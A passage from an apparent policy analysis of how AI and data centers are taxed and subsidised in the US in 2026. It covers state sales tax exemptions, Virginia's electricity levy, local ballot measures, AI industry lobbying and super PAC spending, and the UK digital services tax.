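| Texas | No figure reported | Just over $1 billion |

Ohio's figures are the most reliable because they come from its tax department. The state's forecast for fiscal 2026 was $142 million, though some press accounts mistake the $136 million figure for that forecast. Virginia's range reflects different estimates of the same exemption. Georgia's figures come from press accounts, and Good Jobs First projects a higher cost of $2.5 billion for 2026.

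In late 2024, Ohio officials extrapolated from earlier years to predict that the state's tax exemption for data centers would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025. The forecast was already out of date, because the exemption cost $554 million in 2024, about four times as much. Nobody had much reason to check it, since the companies were happy and the predicted cost was about $11 for each of Ohio's nearly 12 million residents. By 2025 the exemption cost about $130 per resident.

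### Ohio's veto and Ohio's pause

Ohio's legislature voted to end the state's tax exemption for data centers in the summer of 2025 as part of a budget bill. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed the repeal because he thought the state needed the high-tech jobs and construction work. The news outlet Signal Ohio then reported how much the exemption's cost had grown. According to Mint's *States that gave data centres billions in tax breaks*, voter outrage prompted DeWine to pause new applications in May 2026.

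These two decisions are useful to compare because Governor DeWine made both, less than a year apart, and his party controlled the legislature throughout. He could not run for governor again, so he was not protecting his own re-election. The published cost and the level of public interest had changed, and those changes would be especially important under Culpepper's theory. But a pause is a much smaller step than a repeal, and DeWine still said data centers were critical to the economy, so he may have changed his mind less than it appears.

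The legislature's vote is harder to explain this way, because legislators tried to take a concentrated benefit away from large companies even before Signal Ohio published its report. House Speaker Matt Huffman, also a Republican, told reporters, "Whether it's $20 million or $1.2 billion, my position is the same." He thought the industry no longer needed the exemption. Some politicians evidently opposed the subsidy on principle, but the governor's veto kept it in place.

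DeWine's pause did not affect exemptions the state had already granted, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Stein (2026) complained in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment* that these companies would keep a benefit worth about $2 billion a year, counting local sales tax. The pause may help them a little, much as import quotas helped Stigler's oil refiners, because newcomers must now pay tax on equipment that established competitors can buy tax-free. But there is no evidence that the companies asked for the pause, and the state Chamber of Commerce and labor unions warned that it would send investment elsewhere.

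Ohio had done little more by late 2026. A last-minute attempt to pass data center regulations failed on June 10 because of the dispute over the tax break (Donaldson 2026, *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?*). In August, DeWine said the next governor should decide what to do about the exemption (Donaldson 2026, *DeWine*). Utah has also moved to limit its data center incentives or attach conditions to them, Faivre and Cen report.

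Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. In both states, the exemption survived because the governor protected it from a legislature that wanted to limit it. Governors may care more than legislators about announcing large investments, or companies may find it easier to persuade one governor than two chambers.

### Electricity bills and construction sites

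Electricity bills are more visible to Ohioans than the exemption, since no one is billed for their $130 share of it. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves many of the state's data centers, told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers, according to Faivre and Cen. Residential electricity prices nationwide have risen by more than 10% since 2024, according to federal data cited by Akin.

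Data centers can raise or lower household electricity bills. Suppose a utility has costs of $30 million a year and sells 300 million kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then doubles its sales. If serving the data center adds $20 million in costs, the average price falls to 8.3 cents, because the data center shares the cost of the existing lines and equipment. If it adds $40 million, perhaps because the utility has to build new power plants, the average price rises to 11.7 cents.

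CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that Cornell University researchers found higher energy costs linked to AI data centers fell hardest on poorer rural households in 2025. The researchers studied four large power grids from 2020 to 2025 and found that wholesale prices rose most where supply was already tight. A rural utility with spare capacity might still benefit. In Missouri, the head of Callaway Electric Cooperative expects a proposed data center to reduce future rate increases for his 13,000 members.

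Another risk is that a utility builds power lines for a data center that uses less electricity than planned, then charges its other customers for them. Ohio's utility regulator now makes large data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so a data center that reserves 100 megawatts but uses 50 still pays for 85.

Construction made the industry more directly visible. Around 18 Ohio communities had enacted or considered restrictions by the time of DeWine's pause, according to TechRadar's *Ohio suspends data center tax breaks after losing $1.5 billion in revenue*. In Osawatomie, Kansas, neighbors of a proposed data center objected to noise, light and the loss of farmland, Weakley reports in *Osawatomie residents continue to speak out against hyperscale data center*. The local planning commission still approved the project 5 to 3. None of these objections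 depends on the sales tax exemption, but they gave legislators who wanted to end it a much larger audience.

### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia is the world's largest data center market. Its Senate president, Louise Lucas, a Democrat, said the state's tax exemption for data centers had grown from about $1.4 million a year at the start to $1.9 billion. Senate Democrats wanted to end it years before it was due to expire in 2035. The House of Delegates, which Democrats also controlled, disagreed, and the dispute held up the state budget for months.

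Virginia's compromise kept the state's tax exemption for data centers and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on their electricity. Lawmakers passed it on June 22, 2026 as part of a two-year budget of about $75 billion, by 23 to 16 in the Senate and 71 to 22 in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, signed it at the end of the month.

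A data center that uses 100 megawatts all year will owe about $9.6 million under the new tax. If it also buys $500 million of servers that year, the exemption from the 5.3% sales tax saves it $26.5 million, about $17 million more than it owes. Statewide, the new tax recovers roughly a third of the exemption's cost.

According to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the tax covers data centers with at least one megawatt of capacity, even if they do not use the sales tax exemption. Whoever is responsible for the utility account pays, and a company that generates its own electricity owes the tax on that too. Large data centers increasingly build their own power plants, which would otherwise let them avoid the tax.

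The state can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax and must refund the rest in proportion to what each operator paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centers reach that limit when they use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. If they used 60 billion, the state would collect $660 million and return $60 million, so the effective rate would be 1 cent. If they used 110 billion, it would be about half a cent. Once the industry passes the limit, the tax gives operators less reason to save electricity as total use grows. The tax expires on June 30, 2028.

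This is a levy, and it should raise 60 times CAISI's appropriation each year, so its passage is strong evidence against the view that only small levies can pass. As with CAISI's funding, though, the final vote was on a whole budget. Lucas said she would have preferred another method but "had to get a budget," because the government would have shut down without one. The result also fits Peltzman's model, since the industry kept its exemption but has to pay more.

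Both parties in Virginia were divided over the exemption. Most Republicans in both chambers voted against the budget, WVTF's *Legislators, advocates on Virginia’s new data center tax and regulation scheme* (2026) reports. But their leader in the House, Terry Kilgore, welcomed the decision to keep the exemption, while Republican Senator David Suetterlein wanted to end it. Suetterlein complained that working Virginians faced a sales tax increase while "the world's largest corporations" paid none on their data centers, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026). Some legislators have promised to try again to repeal the exemption as soon as 2027.

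### The local votes of 2026

By mid-November, voters had favored limits on data centers in 52 of the 53 local measures decided in 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by Akin. Ballotpedia's own article, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), gives 46 of 47 as of November 13. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected an initiative to slow industrial developments such as data centers, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

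Forty-one of the votes took place on November 3. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* says the most common measure limited a data center's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts. Other measures paused construction for a fixed period, such as 180 days. Some were outright bans, including one in Alhambra, California, that won 84% of the vote. In Ohio, voters in twelve cities amended their charters to prohibit very large data centers.

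Many local measures reached the ballot only after angry residents collected signatures, so exit polls are better evidence of what voters in general think. In a CBS poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to Mayer Brown. NBC found large majorities against one in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Most Republicans in the CBS poll were also opposed, but they voted mainly for Republican candidates, so for many of them party mattered more than data centers.

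The few direct votes on subsidies are more relevant here than opposition to nearby data centers, because a person can oppose a data center next door and have no opinion about sales tax. These votes are also less one-sided. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters chose to require the city to ask them before creating a large tax incremental district, in which the extra property tax from a development helps pay for it. But on December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

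The company in Clarksville will lease the project from the city and make agreed payments in place of taxes. Construction had started earlier in the year, and the vote was about financing, not whether to build. Residents who expected the noise and traffic either way may have decided to at least get the payments.

In other places, voters had no say on the subsidy. A Missouri judge ruled in March that residents of Independence could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Some people who voted to restrict construction may therefore have preferred to vote against a tax break.

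### What the neighbors have at stake

People living beside a planned data center could lose their quiet evenings and some of their homes' value. Because these losses are concentrated among neighbors, the people affected can easily find each other. In Clarksville, opponents needed only 425 signatures to force each vote. General taxpayers had paid for these exemptions for years without organizing, much as Olson would have expected. The subsidy came under political threat after the industry it supported had also provoked organized local opposition.

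Public funding for AI safety research has no such opponents. Doubling CAISI's budget would not raise anyone's electricity bill or pave over fields, and it would cost about 1% of what Ohio gave up in state sales tax. The exemptions were also easy to attack because they subsidized some of the world's richest companies. Their unpopularity is therefore poor evidence that voters would object to paying for safety tests.

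It is better evidence about public computing programs such as CalCompute, NAIRR and Europe's gigafactories, which need their own data centers or rented space in others. A grant of computing time to a university might be popular in the legislature but still face opposition in the town where the government wants to put the computers.

### Jobs, property taxes and pledges

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says the industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in Virginia, pays billions in taxes each year and supports tens of thousands of jobs. Its president, Josh Levi, accused legislators of breaking the state's commitments and warned that companies would now prefer other states.

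Data centers bring investment, but it is hard to know how much of it would have come without state tax exemptions. About 90% of Virginia's data centers have used the state's exemption. This is weak evidence that the exemption attracted them, because companies would also claim it if they had already decided to build there.

Suppose a data center would owe $57.5 million in sales tax without the exemption and brings the state $20 million in other taxes. The exemption costs the state $57.5 million if the data center would have come anyway, but the state gains $20 million if it would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The exemption pays for itself only if at least about three-quarters of the data centers that use it would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The $20 million is invented, and a higher figure would lower the share needed.

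The job requirements are modest. To qualify in Virginia, a data center normally has to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs. If all $150 million were spent on exempt equipment, the state would give up about $159,000 in tax per job. In economically distressed areas, the minimums are $70 million and 10 jobs, or about $371,000 per job. These figures would be lower if they included construction jobs, which are the main reason building unions support the exemptions, and higher if they included later purchases of replacement servers.

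Property tax revenue is a better argument for the exemptions, at least for the places that host data centers. On December 1, commissioners in Callaway County, Missouri unanimously approved a tax break for a data center planned by the AI infrastructure company Crusoe. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) reports that Crusoe will make payments in place of part of its personal property tax, which covers equipment. Crusoe's representative said the agreement would bring in almost $100 million over 25 years. The county's lawyer cited a projection of $227 million for firefighting agencies and nearly $500 million for schools. The larger figures presumably include the property tax on the land and buildings, which Crusoe will still owe.

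Supporters of the project made these forecasts, and the Ohio figures are a reason to be careful with 25-year forecasts about data centers. Still, the prospect of the money drew support from employees of the local ambulance district and fire department, who spoke in favor of the deal, and from a school superintendent, on condition that the county did not exempt real estate. A county that gets the property tax can reasonably welcome a data center even if the sales tax exemption is a bad deal for the state.

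Developers have also started to offer host communities more. Shortly after the November elections, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge" (WVXU, *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). The group's members promise to be open about their plans, pay for their own power, support the grid, use less water, fit projects to the community, create local jobs and invest locally.

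*How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (Rosado, 2026), an opinion column that favors the industry, describes more specific commitments by some companies. CoreWeave signed a binding 20-year agreement with Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that limits its water use. Google is paying Cedar Rapids, Iowa, $400,000 a year for 15 years to compensate for noise and land use. Each annual payment equals Iowa's 6% sales tax on less than $7 million of servers.

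The companies made seven promises in the pledge, but none was to give up a tax exemption. They have more reason to make concessions to neighbors, who can block a project, than to taxpayers, most of whom have never tried to. The exemptions therefore still cost state budgets as much as before, and legislators in Ohio and Virginia will have to decide in 2027 whether to keep paying for them.

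## Lobbying and campaign money in the 2026 elections

The disputes over taxes, liability and data centers gave AI companies a large stake in the November 2026 elections. Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with so much at stake will organize, while taxpayers and the people AI might harm will not. The companies and their investors did organize quickly, but they split into rival camps, one of which spent more than $63 million to help candidates who wanted stricter rules.

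### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government have to disclose their spending every quarter. The table gives the totals for five AI developers and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use.

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
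| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | – |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.6 million | About $3 million | – |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | About $6 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, those for Alphabet and Microsoft from Raw Story, and Meta's from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, published the first-quarter figures. The second-quarter figures are from *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), in which Issue One, a political reform group, reviewed the filings.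 Meta's third-quarter figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The remaining figures, including Nvidia's for 2025, are from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spend the most, but they also have social networks, search engines and office software to protect. The newer companies' lobbying is growing much faster. Anthropic first lobbied the federal government in March 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $5.7 million, nearly twice its 2025 total. Issue One found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41 million in the first half of 2026, only 8% more than a year earlier.

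Nvidia's figures are the least certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined third-quarter spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, whereas the figures in the table add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different definitions of lobbying, with Nvidia using the one in tax law and the other two using the one in the lobbying law.

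Much of this lobbying was about issues other than taxes or liability. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects in the second quarter. In the third quarter, the company also reported lobbying on a bill that would shift some electricity costs from households to data center companies. OpenAI talked to officials about cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other.

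The sums are also small compared with what the companies could lose. A 3% tax on AI revenue would cost Anthropic and OpenAI about $4 billion a year, based on their reported figures. Cutting the chance of such a tax by one percentage point would be worth $40 million to them for each year the tax would have lasted. At their third-quarter rate, the two companies spend less than $15 million a year on all federal lobbying.

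The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that interest groups spend surprisingly little on politics, considering how much governments can give them or take away. The companies may have thought the tax too unlikely in 2026 to be worth fighting. They may also have doubted that more lobbying money would change many votes. The disclosures also leave out campaign spending, and some of the largest political donations came from the industry's executives and investors personally.

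### Leading the Future and its opponents

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI startups, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs are political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future says it and its affiliates raised $125 million by the end of 2025.

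The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of federal records. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The group has one affiliate that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

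Leading the Future wanted a single national AI policy in place of many state laws, but its advertisements were often about other subjects. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that it planned to discuss popular subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI. It took this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had used it successfully in 2024. A group that agreed with Culpepper that business does better when voters aren't thinking about its issue would behave roughly this way.

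Meta set up its own committees to influence elections in the states, where legislators were writing most of the AI laws. By February 2026 it had announced $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project.

The main network on the other side was Public First, which supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight of AI. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave money. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the network can't use Anthropic's donations to influence elections, so other donors presumably paid for its campaign advertisements.

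### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win in November.

Leading the Future entered the New York House primary in November 2025 and spent more than $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts in immigration enforcement. According to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Bores said he had quit over that work. The attack was odd because one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

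Spending $8 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as a response to the act alone. The law's charge on developers should be small, and defeating him in a congressional race would not remove it. But if the spending reduced the chance of a $100 million-a-year federal levy by 8 percentage points, it would pay for itself in the levy's first year. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and other politicians took his defeat as a warning about opposing the cryptocurrency industry.

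Super PACs that favored AI safety rules responded to the attack by spending more than $19 million for Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. More than $13 million came from a committee in the Public First network and $3.3 million from a committee funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor. Another $2.5 million came from a group with donors who work in AI or have links to the AI safety movement. Employees of AI companies also gave over $450,000 directly to his campaign.

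Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23 by about 39% to 35%, with most votes counted. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent at least $10 million to help him. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that roughly matched the $19 million that super PACs spent for Bores, so the rich lobby was opposing a candidate who also had plenty of money behind him.

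It is hard to tell whether either side's money mattered. On Kalshi, a betting market, Bores had a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. An April poll had him nine points behind, while May polls put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. He did better after the industry attacked him, perhaps because the attack brought him national press coverage. But he would probably have become better known during the campaign anyway, and much of the money for him arrived too late to explain his early gains.

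Leading the Future's victory also didn't put an ally in Congress. Lasher supported a national pause on data center construction, which would cost the industry much more than the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

In April, during the campaign, Bores proposed a tax on the use of AI and on shares in the leading developers, with the money distributed to the public to compensate for lost jobs. The attacks on him had begun five months earlier, so they weren't a response to the tax. The primary is therefore a poor guide to how the industry would treat a member of Congress it objected to mainly for proposing a large levy.

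### Why the industry divided

Olson's theory doesn't predict what happens when a handful of companies disagree about their common interest. In the Bores race, OpenAI's president and investors funded one side, while Anthropic's investors and allies funded the other.

Part of the explanation may be that the frontier laws affect investors and developers differently. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI startups, most of them far too small for the laws to cover. But those startups buy or build on larger models, and legislators could later extend the laws to the startups themselves. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so the RAISE Act requires little more of it. An investor with hundreds of small stakes could reasonably worry more about the precedent than a large developer does about the rule itself.

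A more cynical explanation, consistent with Stigler's view of regulation, is that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. Larsen's investment in the company makes this somewhat plausible. However, OpenAI and Google also publish safety frameworks and can afford auditors as easily as Anthropic can, so Anthropic seems unlikely to gain enough over them to justify spending tens of millions of dollars. A simpler explanation is that its founders believe AI could be very dangerous, though the company could also enjoy the favorable publicity.

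OpenAI was also divided. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after heavy criticism from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

The two networks disagreed mainly about safety rules and whether federal law should override state law. They might agree much more about a tax that took billions of dollars from both sides. The 2026 campaign offers little evidence on this, but one case suggests that Public First, at least, didn't make opposition to taxes a condition of its support. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survived a primary challenge in March with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. In August she joined Greg Casar in introducing his tax on tokens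 and AI revenue.

Public First is also a partial exception to the idea that diffuse interests have no lobby. Millions of people would benefit if safety rules prevented a disaster, and in 2026 they had a campaign organization with more money than many industries have. But Olson was right that ordinary beneficiaries wouldn't pay for it. Most of the money seems to have come from one company and a few wealthy donors, some of whom made their fortunes from AI. If they stopped giving, the public could not easily replace them.

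### What voters told pollsters

Polls during 2026 showed that the public was worried about AI and wanted the government to do more. The Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults were concerned that the government would not regulate it enough, the Los Angeles Times reported. Gallup found in May that 7 in 10 opposed building data centers near them. In another Gallup poll, the share who thought AI did "more harm than good" had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

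These questions don't show which way of paying for AI safety people would prefer. A person who wants more regulation might favor government testing, a tax, lawsuits or all three, and someone who opposes a nearby data center may never have thought about any of them. Pollsters could learn more by describing the same $100 million safety program to three random groups of voters, telling the first that general revenue would pay for it, the second that a charge on AI companies would, and the third that companies would instead have to compensate anyone their systems harmed. If the common view is right about voters as well as lobbies, the first group should be the most supportive. The polling on data centers and big technology companies makes the opposite seem more likely.

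Even a clear majority in such a survey wouldn't determine what Congress does. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, yet the act's sponsor got 35% of the vote in one of the most Democratic districts in the state. Voters were choosing a representative rather than deciding on a bill, and both leading candidates promised to restrain the industry. Some who liked the law presumably preferred Lasher's experience or trusted Nadler's endorsement.

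Wording also matters, because poll questions usually leave out opponents' arguments. Suppose 65% of people support a tax on AI companies when a pollster first asks about it. If an industry campaign then warns that the tax will raise prices and help China, and a third of those supporters change their minds, support falls to about 43%. Legislators know this can happen, and may pay less attention to an early poll than to how popular a proposal would be after a few million dollars of advertising against it.

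Support for a policy can also be broad without being strong. Voting against a popular tax is the safer choice for a legislator if its supporters will vote for her either way and its opponents would fund a rival if she backed it. This changes if enough voters care about AI to switch candidates over it, which is why the November exit polls are interesting.

### The results in November

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and lead the new Senate 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

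The 56% may include people who voted mainly on other issues, since voters can call several issues a major factor at once. HR NEWS reported that polls before the election suggested voters didn't rank AI especially high among the issues that would decide their votes. Both findings can be true, because someone who votes mainly on the cost of living might also truthfully call data centers a major factor, particularly if she blames them for her electricity bill.

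The exit poll also doesn't measure how many people voted differently because of AI. Suppose 90% of the voters who called it a major factor would have supported the same candidate anyway. The other 10% are 5.6% of the electorate. If all of them switched from Republicans to Democrats, the gap between the parties would move by about 11 percentage points, enough to change many races, but if half switched each way, it wouldn't move. The switching probably favored Democrats somewhat, since many of them ran against the technology industry, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections whether or not AI is an issue.

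Some races fit the idea that opposing the industry had become popular. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centers (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier bills, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. These wins give politicians worried by what happened to Bores some encouraging examples.

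The committees' own results look impressive for the industry until one asks who the candidates were.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose 40 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 40% chance. About 41 would then win on average, matching the actual result, even if the group's money had no effect. Public First's lower success rate doesn't prove that its money was less useful, since it may have backed candidates in harder races.

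Candidates backed by Leading the Future lost several contests where its money might have made a difference. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Its Republican affiliate also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But Republicans did badly everywhere that year, so these losses don't show that AI money hurt them. In Texas, Elon Musk spent about $224 million to help Republicans, and Democrats still won nearly every statewide race.

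Both networks had spent most heavily in primaries, where turnout is lower and many voters don't know the candidates. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two, and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. It attributed the drop after the primaries to AI's growing unpopularity. Leading the Future said primaries were a better time to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. That would apply in any year, but it doesn't explain why Brockman and Conway pulled back.

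Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory. A donation to a likely winner might still get the donor a meeting later, when a committee is deciding on an exemption that few voters will read about.

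### Money and the status quo

Political scientists have studied the value of such access across many issues, so that their findings don't depend on one unusual election. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002. For each issue, they compared the resources of each side with what the government did. The side with more money won about as often as the side with less. On roughly 60% of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

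Baumgartner and his colleagues didn't conclude that money is useless. One reason for the weak link is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so the two sides' total resources may not differ much. In the Bores race, for example, billionaires paid for both campaigns. Another reason is that existing policy reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, who can win by preventing change. Their opponents have to persuade busy officials that the issue deserves attention, then get a bill through every stage of Congress.

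The advantage of the status quo explains AI policy in 2025 and 2026 rather well. Industry lobbying could explain why the new federal taxes and liability bills had not passed, but not why Congress also failed to pass most of what the industry wanted. The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1, and Lummis's proposal to give developers limited immunity stayed in committee. Even the uncontroversial bill to expand CAISI, which cost companies nothing, was still waiting for a floor vote in September.

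The study can't rule out every kind of influence. Its sample came from issues on which lobbyists were already active, so it would miss a tax that legislators were afraid to propose. Leading the Future seems to have wanted that kind of influence when it targeted Bores, but there is little sign of it so far. In the four months after his defeat, members of Congress from both parties introduced or drafted several new bills to tax data centers, tax AI revenue or make developers pay for hacking. Sponsors such as Sanders and Hawley may be unusually hard to frighten, though, and there is no record of members who quietly decide not to cosponsor a bill.

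The data also predate super PACs, which became legal in 2010. A company that could credibly threaten to spend $8 million against a single House member might have more influence than the lobbyists Baumgartner's team interviewed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, doubts that the threat will work in 2027. He expects legislators to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending.

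Leading the Future can reasonably answer that it doesn't need a majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He is right about most safety and liability bills, but Democrats could still pass a tax through budget reconciliation. The industry's best protection against that is President Trump's veto, which doesn't depend on how many of the 48 candidates feel indebted to those who helped them.

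## Digital services taxes compared with general taxation

Congress has debated taxes on AI companies without passing one, but other governments have taxed the revenue of large technology firms for years. A digital services tax applies to what a company earns from a country's users through activities such as online advertising, wherever the company has its offices. The UK and around 30 other countries have introduced one in the past decade, according to the research group TaxWatch. They didn't design these taxes for AI, but the results show what happens after a levy on a few technology firms becomes law.

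### How the British tax works

Countries normally tax a company's profits where it has staff, offices or factories. A search engine can earn a lot from British users with few staff or offices in Britain. The UK announced its digital services tax in 2018 and introduced it in April 2020, as a stopgap until governments agreed on new rules for which countries can tax the profits of multinational companies.

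The UK's digital services tax is 2% of revenue from search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces. A business group owes it only if it earns more than £500 million a year from these activities worldwide and more than £25 million of that from UK users. The first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt.

HMRC's *Digital Services Tax Manual*, written by the UK tax authority for its own staff, gives the example of a social media platform with £510 million of worldwide revenue, including £125 million from UK users. Both figures are above the thresholds, so the platform owes 2% of the £100 million left after subtracting the £25 million allowance, which is £2 million. If its worldwide revenue had been £499 million, it would have owed nothing.

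The real cost is usually lower, because most companies can deduct the tax from their taxable profits. At the 25% corporation tax rate, deducting the £2 million would save a profitable platform £500,000.

A low-margin group can choose to pay a rate equal to 80% of its operating margin instead of the 2% rate. If the platform's margin were 1%, its rate would be 0.8% and it would owe £800,000. If it were losing money on the service, it would owe nothing. The choice helps only companies with margins below 2.5%, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025).

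### Five groups paid 90% of it

Eighteen groups paid £358 million under the UK's digital services tax for its first year, 2020–21. Five of them paid £324 million, or 90%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022). Those five averaged about £65 million each, and the other 13 averaged less than £3 million. HMRC can't name taxpayers, but Amazon, Apple, eBay and Google have said publicly that they paid the tax or expected to.

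The number of payers has since grown to 32, from 28 a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). Revenue has grown faster. The figures below count revenue when the government received it, so they don't match the audit office's total for the first tax year. The last figure is from Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), and the others are from the government's review.

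| Financial year | Receipts |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380 million |
| 2022–23 | £576 million |
| 2023–24 | £678 million |
| 2024–25 | £808 million |
| 2025–26 | £944 million |

The UK's digital services tax raised more in its first year than the £275 million HMRC had forecast. That forecast included a 20% reduction for expected avoidance. HMRC saw none, and the government's review five years later still reported no avoidance or fraud. Setting up the tax cost £6.3 million, less than 2% of its first-year revenue.

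The payers had a reason to object, since 13 of the 18 paid more in digital services tax than in corporation tax. Together they paid £358 million in digital services tax and £351 million in corporation tax, although both sums were small beside the £3.2 billion of value-added tax (VAT) that they sent to the government.

### Sellers and advertisers got part of the bill

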